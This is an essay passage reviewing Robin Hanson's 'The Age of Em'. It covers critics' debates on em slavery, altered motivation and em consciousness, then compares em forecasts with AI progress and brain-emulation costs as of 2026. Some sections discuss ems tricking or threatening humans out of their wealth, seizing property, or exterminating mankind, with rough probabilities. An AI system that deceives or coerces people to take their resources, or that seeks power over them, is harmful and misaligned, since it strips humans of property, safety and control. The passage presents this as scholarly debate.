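### Docile workers and altered minds

Caplan also asked why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any private life. If they did, Hanson's chapters on love, religion and friendship would describe the wrong people. Hanson replied that workers can be more submissive than we are and still resemble us. Between 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week on average, and we still understand them by comparing them with ourselves. He added that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots.

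Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages. A random number generator picked them from the chapters on economics, organization and sociology. In *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, Caplan judged 23 passages and declared Hanson 80 percent wrong. Hanson replied in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, where he set four of the passages aside and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19, or 63 percent. Half of the 12 came from Caplan's premise that ems would be robot-like, and without them the figure fell to 31 percent. The percentages mean little because both men were grading their own dispute, but the exercise showed how much depends on which people employers choose to copy.

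Caplan also expected ems to be slaves. In another post (Econlib, 2016), he argued that owners have trouble driving human slaves hard because they don't know what each one can do. An em's owner could find out by running a few dozen copies under threat of death, and would then punish any later copy that fell short of their results. Caplan's historical example was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and built the bomb quickly.

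Hanson did not rule out slavery, but he thought that threats of pain help mainly with routine physical work, and that most people in history, even in competitive societies, have not been slaves. The blogger Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, called some statements in Hanson's survey of that history simply wrong. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either trust that their ems would be treated decently or die against their will.

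Hanson's economic argument is that an owner gains little by enslaving a worker whose wage barely covers upkeep. This would be convincing if wages fell all the way to upkeep, but he allows them to be up to four times the cost of hardware and utilities. At the top of that range, an owner who paid only for upkeep could take three quarters of an em's earnings.

Alexander liked the book and recommended it. His main objection was that he expected ems to soon become "effectively inhuman", whomever employers scanned. Researchers could test a change on thousands of copies of the same mind and restore any that went wrong from a backup. They could imitate a stimulant in one brain region and leave the rest alone, so that a worker's attention never drifted. They could also give employers control of the brain's reward center, which Alexander considered worse than slavery. An em in that condition would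 want only to do its current task. He pictured an economy of such workers growing forever to no human purpose.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that much of what looks like waste in a human mind is useful. He argued that breaks raise productivity even in motivated workers, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love and sex help people form and maintain relationships, which matter at work too. He pointed out that Alexander held a demanding job and wrote long essays in his spare time, and said there would be demand in an em economy for many copies of him much as he was.

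Hanson's reply is persuasive about cutting parts out of a mind, but it doesn't address changes to the reward center. An employer could decide what gave an em pleasure while leaving its curiosity and relationships intact. Hanson's own wage estimate assumes 1,000 useful tweaks, and it would be surprising if none of them affected motivation. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) also identifies the assumption that human-level minds are hard to understand as one of Hanson's most uncertain. If that assumption is false, most of the book's sociology no longer holds, though the wage forecast would still stand.

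### Whether an em's life matters

Hanson said he was leaving aside whether ems are conscious. Caplan didn't believe him. He thought the whole book rested on an unstated premise, "Ems are just as human as you or me", and that someone undecided would have given half the pages to biological humans. Hanson gave them about 2 percent. Hanson replied that avoiding words like "people" would have made the book unreadable, and that little happens to humans in a year or two. Caplan found the second point bizarre, since in Hanson's account humans become fabulously rich almost overnight.

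Caplan is right about the premise. Hanson writes in the *Introduction* that ems "think and feel like humans" and can be proud, ashamed, hopeful or afraid. His claim that "to most ems, it seems good to be an em" depends on ems having feelings, as do parts of the 1994 essay.

Sarah O'Connor, who reviewed the book for the *Financial Times*, thought it succeeded on its own terms but was briefest on the most profound questions, including those about rights and morality. "Still, it does leave a hole," she wrote. In *FT Reviews Age of Em*, Hanson agreed that the book was a first step and hoped others would develop the scenario further.

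Hanson's comments on death mostly predict how ems will feel about it. An em that sends off a spur will ask itself, "Do I want to remember this?", and will not think of the spur's end as dying. Ems will worry much more about mind theft, because a thief who has a copy of someone can torture it or put it to work. Alexander pointed out that the forecast could hold even if ems are wrong about death, because, as in the 1994 essay, those who take the relaxed view will leave the most copies. Whether they are right matters a great deal for judging the em world, because Hanson expects most ems at any moment to be spurs. If ending a spur is a death, a large part of the population may be within a day of dying.

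Baum found the book's case for wanting such a world unpersuasive, and called its proposal to subsidize the technology "tenuous at best and quite possibly dangerous". Hanson said he had tried not to take much of a position. Yet his policy recommendations include speeding up research on cell models. He thinks the transition would be most dangerous if cell models came last, so speeding them up could make it safer, but it could also bring ems sooner.

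### Humans on their investments

Humans earn no wages in this world, but they begin by owning everything. Hanson's "reasonable hope" is that they live like retirees, protected by laws and financial institutions that ems also rely on. If returns kept pace with an economy that doubled monthly, $1,000 would grow to about $4 million in a year. In a passage Baum quotes, Hanson says people who own nothing and get no help are "likely to starve".

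Baum thought even this too optimistic, because ems so much smarter than humans could trick or threaten them out of their wealth. Hanson replied that clever people have always lived beside less clever ones without taking everything they own. Caplan was more worried about the ems' speed. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, he calculated, the chance over one human year would be about 40 percent. That figure requires about 100 generations, but a kilo-em experiences 1,000 years in a human year, or 40 generations of 25 years, which lowers the chance to about 18 percent. The 0.5 percent was only an illustration, and Caplan is still right that a risk that looks small to ems could be large for humans.

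The sociologist Steve Fuller compared the humans in Hanson's scenario to animals in a wildlife sanctuary and called the arrangement "trans-species paternalism". He argued that ems might come to neglect humans, as humans neglect other primates, because ems would find human needs hard to understand. He suggested a "zoopolis", a political order that gives other species a formal place in its laws. Hanson rejected the sanctuary comparison in *Fuller on Age of Em*, saying that humans would share the ems' legal and political institutions and that only high prices would keep them away from em cities.

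Hanson also expected ems to feel closer to humans than humans feel to ems. He wrote that only half of the people who imagine stepping into a *Star Trek* transporter think they would be the person who steps out, while nearly everyone who imagines stepping out thinks they are the person who went in. But he conceded that after enough change, ems might come to see humans more as we see animals.

Hanson and Caplan debated the subject in New York in October 2016. Caplan later wrote in Econlib (2016) that Hanson had admitted to a 30 percent chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant to say at most 30 percent, but was not sure what he had said.

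## Ems or AI first: the forecast from 2016 to 2026

Hanson's predictions about em clans, wages and cities all depend on ems arriving before any other machine can do human work. In *The Age of Em*, he guessed that ems would arrive within roughly a century, when other AI had come less than halfway to human-level ability. If AI reaches that level first, ems will have to compete with AI that may be much cheaper.

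### A survey of about fifteen researchers

Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he went to a conference in his old specialty, the use of probability in AI. He estimated in *AI Progress Estimate* that over the previous 20 years the field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked experts he met elsewhere the same question. Melanie Mitchell said 5 percent for analogical reasoning, Claire Cardie said 20 percent for natural language processing, and Wendy Hall said less than 1 percent for computer-assisted training.

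At 5 to 10 percent every 20 years, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. A century would cover a quarter to a half of it, which is presumably the source of the book's "less than half." Hanson thought a broadly capable AI would take even longer, because it would need human-level skill in most subfields.

The calculation assumes a constant pace, but the answers cast doubt on that. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014, since updated) lists them by year. All three reports of no acceleration date from 2012. The four people who reported acceleration answered between 2014 and 2016, when deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was spreading through the field.

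Even modest acceleration greatly shortens the estimate. Suppose a field covers 10 percent of the distance in its first 20 years and then doubles its pace every 20 years. It covers 20 percent in the next 20 years and 40 percent in the 20 after that. It covers the full distance about 48 years after the first 20, compared with 180 years at a constant pace.

The sample was also small and unusual. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, had asked machine learning researchers a similar question in 2016. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates both sets of answers in the same way, counting from 2020:

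| Who answered | Number of people | Median years to human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

Hanson noted that he had asked only people with 20 years' experience, which seems to explain part of the gap. Veterans may be harder to fool, or their averages may include many slow early years. Two thirds of the 2016 respondents thought progress was speeding up. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, suggested that Hanson's small sample might have happened to include slow subfields or researchers who were hard to impress.

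A larger problem is that the method treats AI as a collection of separate fields, each advancing to human level on its own. But with large language models, one approach to training improved translation, programming, question answering and mathematics together. Someone who had spent 20 years on any one of those problems had little reason to expect this.

### What Hanson thinks now

After the book, Hanson turned to AI built from software. George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis* describes a three-year project, starting in May 2016, with a budget of $264,525 from the foundation Open Philanthropy. He proposed to assume that software tools would steadily accumulate until they reached human-level AI, with no single developer in control, and to work out the social consequences as he had for ems. He expected this transition to be easier to forecast than the one to ems. Software that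 falls short of human ability can be worth a lot, unlike an almost-working em, so the economy would start to change long before AI could do everything. This prediction has held up well, since more than a billion people now use AI that cannot yet replace most of them.

In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still put human-level AI at least a century away. He said his view of intelligence could change if he saw examples of big, sudden innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. He also suggested tracking the automation of US jobs to measure AI progress.

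The jobs measure has changed much less than the technology. In a 2025 podcast interview with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, one of the guests said that AI has automated only a tiny share of the economy, and that extrapolating this share, as Hanson likes to do, gives a forecast of centuries. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a forum post, quotes a later summary by Hanson in which he expects the next great economic transition "sometime in the next few centuries" if past trends continue, and objects to relying on such trends. In Hanson's own scenario, the share of jobs done by ems would be zero every year until the first one worked, so extrapolating that share even a year earlier would not predict ems at all.

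Hanson also bet Matthew Barnett that ems would come before de novo AGI (artificial general intelligence). Barnett posted the question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* on the forecasting site Metaculus, where 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3 percent chance of winning in autumn 2024. Forecasters on the same site gave him a 1 percent chance of winning another bet, that OpenAI's GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025.

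By 2026 Hanson had softened the forecast without dropping it. In an interview for Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he said he had come to fear, and perhaps expect, that the future in his book would be "put off for longer than I had hoped". He agreed that ems are not obviously the first kind of AI people will get, but still saw "a substantial chance" that they will be the first to reach human level. He also argued that if the future deserves a hundred books, a 1 percent chance is enough to justify writing one about a scenario, and said that his has at least that chance.

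Hanson still thinks ems are easier to analyze than other AI, even now that language models exist, but that has no bearing on which will arrive first.

### AI in late 2026

Hanson's 1994 essay named mathematics as one of the first trades that uploads would enter. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, without any brain emulation, and the Lean proof checker's community certified it the next day.

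AI does worse at some other kinds of research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better, but the method was not new to them. An em of the method's inventor would presumably have had the inventor's ability from the start, which AI still doesn't reliably match.

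Forecasts of when AI will close this gap vary widely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel hosted the same month, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation.

Employment forecasts are much more moderate. In Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, forecasters expect total US employment to be about 3 percent lower by 2035, with a 17.2 percent fall in the occupations most exposed to AI and a 4.6 percent rise in the least exposed. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also expects a slow adjustment. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects the jobs of the future to be radically different.

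### Emulation in 2026

Ems would have to arrive very soon to beat even Erdil's date. Max Schons, writing for Asimov Press, estimated that a convincing mouse emulation might cost about a billion dollars in the 2030s, and the first human emulation might cost tens of billions by the late 2040s. Both estimates depend on someone first emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons. He called this timeline optimistic and said the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later.

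*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, details the remaining work. The best simulation of a whole animal is BAAIWorm, a model of the roundworm *C. elegans*. It reproduces basic movement but cannot learn, and it does not copy any particular worm, although biologists have had the species' complete wiring diagram for nearly four decades. Researchers finished a map of the adult fruit fly's wiring in 2024, and early simulations of some of its circuits look promising. No one has a complete map for a mouse.

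The main limits on scanning a human brain are money and machines. With today's electron microscopes, a scan would take about 190,000 years of machine time and cost about $100 billion. A newer method swells the tissue with a gel so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve the connections. According to the memo, an optimized version could scan a brain in a year with 16,000 microscopes, for about $4 billion, but no one has yet combined the necessary parts. Fewer than 500 people in the world work specifically on brain emulation, and their funding is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI.

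### What a wiring map leaves out

A wiring map shows which cells connect to which. To run an emulation from it, engineers also need to know how each type of cell responds to signals and how its connections change with experience. Biophysicists have good equations for the response, which takes milliseconds. The changes are much harder to model because they take hours or days and depend on the chemistry inside the cell. To measure them directly, researchers would have to watch individual connections in a living brain, but the methods that show those connections in detail destroy the tissue. Electron microscope images also show shapes without chemistry, so researchers cannot use them to distinguish one receptor protein from another.

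Most demonstrations and cost estimates therefore hold the connections fixed. Such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form memories, which even a spur would need to do for its few hours of work.

Getting the learning rules slightly wrong could be worse than leaving them out. Antidepressants, sleep loss and small genetic differences all affect how people learn and feel. According to the memo, an em with faulty rules would probably resemble someone on long-term medication, or possibly someone drunk or insane. Hanson had warned of madness in 1994. His comparison with old software still holds, but engineers have to understand the machine, which includes the learning rules, and almost nobody is working on those.

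### An em at $40,000 an hour

A finished em would also be very expensive to run. The same author estimates that one em at human speed would occupy about 20,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, and cost $40,000 an hour. This estimate may be too low, since the author also says the em's connections fill 3 to 5 petabytes of memory, which would require at least 37,500 chips at 80 gigabytes each. Current links between chips would limit the em to about five times human speed. Even at that speed, an hour of the em's work would cost $8,000, while a senior human professional costs about $200 an hour.

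The subsistence wage in Hanson's argument would then be 40 to 200 times the human wage, and nobody would make copies. Kilo-ems, which run 1,000 times faster than humans, would not be feasible. The simulation has to update every cell 10,000 times per second of the em's experience, so a kilo-em would have a tenth of a microsecond for each update, and a single exchange of messages between chips takes about ten times as long.

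These prices don't refute Hanson, because he was writing about hardware decades in the future. If the cost of computing halved every two years, an em at human speed would match the $200 professional in about 15 years. But AI would get cheaper too. The 20,000 chips that run one em could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. To compete, ems would need savings that don't also help AI, such as a much simpler model of the brain. Hanson expected large savings of this kind early on. They are possible, but the memo's author doubts they would ever be enough.

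AI might speed up emulation. The author guesses that a first em would still take at least six months after human-level AI arrives, and more likely over a year, because someone would have to grow cells, test the method on mice and slice up a human brain. By then the AI would have had a year to improve.

### Should anyone try to speed it up?

Hanson recommended faster research on cell models, to make a sudden transition to ems less likely. Opponents of emulation research see cell modeling as one of its most dangerous parts. They argue that researchers would understand pieces of the brain long before they could copy a whole one. An accurate model of how a single neuron learns, for instance, could not emulate a person but might be very useful to a company building AI. Researchers would also be tempted to fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning, which would make the result more capable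 without making it more human. A secret project might keep such findings from AI companies, but it would need to stay secret for many years.

The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. This doesn't fully answer the opponents, who are worried about a project that nearly succeeds. The estimate is an average over projects, most of which achieve little.

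Supporters of emulation value it because an em would begin with human values. Copies of a trusted person could do safety research or oversee AI, and an em might carefully enhance itself into something both superhuman and humane. A related hope came up in January 2026, when Sandberg debated Yudkowsky and two other futurists, Max More and Natasha Vita-More. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the idea that augmenting human brains may be safer if no one can make powerful AI share human aims, which Yudkowsky doubted.

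An em's human origin guarantees less than this suggests, because people do not always behave well with great power, and an em would hold it in circumstances no human has experienced. The first scan would also kill the volunteer. According to the memo, ems could matter only if governments halted AI development worldwide for long enough to build them. It gives a 1 percent chance that such a halt happens and that ems are useful during it. Spending $100 million now might bring ems forward by about nine days. With a generous allowance for how much ems would help, these estimates imply that the money would lower the risk of catastrophe by about three in a million. Most of the inputs are guesses, as the memo acknowledges, but one of them would have to be wrong by a large factor to make emulation look urgent.

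### Which conclusions need a human mind?

Hanson's argument about wages applies to any worker that can be copied for less than a human earns. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, already meet this condition in some offices. Jason Furman once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had a staff of about 35. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of its work, a suggestion many of his former colleagues disliked.

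His example also shows how AI differs from an em. An em of a good economist could replace any of the 35, including the director. AI that does only part of the work makes the remaining ten more productive, and they might earn more. In Hanson's formula, copies compete with every worker at once, so wages fall as soon as copying starts. With AI, wages may fall later, or in one occupation at a time. Furman also worries about young people who would have learned by doing the work that AI now does. An em economy has less of this problem, because each copy starts out fully trained.

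Spurs and clans don't depend on the copied mind being human. Spurs apply to AI almost unchanged. People routinely start a copy of an AI agent for one task and end it when the task is done. Clans apply in part, since a few models do a large share of the work and every copy of a model has the same strengths and faults.

Hanson's predictions about values depend on ems being copies of people. He expected lenders to seek out people who would accept a hard life, and those people's copies to fill the world. An AI model doesn't have to agree to be copied, and its owner collects whatever it earns above its running costs. The models that spread are therefore the ones developers choose to train and customers choose to buy. Alexander feared that employers would gain control over ems' motivation, and AI developers routinely do something close to this when they train models by rewarding the behavior they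 want. Hanson's chapters on friendship, marriage and retirement have no obvious counterpart in AI, though the fear of mind theft resembles companies' worry that someone will steal their models.

Hanson's growth forecast depends on workers that factories can make, whether or not those workers are human. People are now betting on a much milder version of that forecast. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win $240,000 if US output per person rises by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. Otherwise they pay $60,000 to Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Their side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of such growth above 20 percent.

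The wording "per person" would matter a great deal in an em world. If statisticians counted ems as people, output per person could fall while total output soared, because most of the population would live near subsistence. Nobody counts AI agents in the population, so the same growth would appear as a huge rise in average income, even if few people received it. Growth of 15 percent a year is also much slower than Hanson forecast, since it doubles an economy in about five years and he expected ems to do it in a month.
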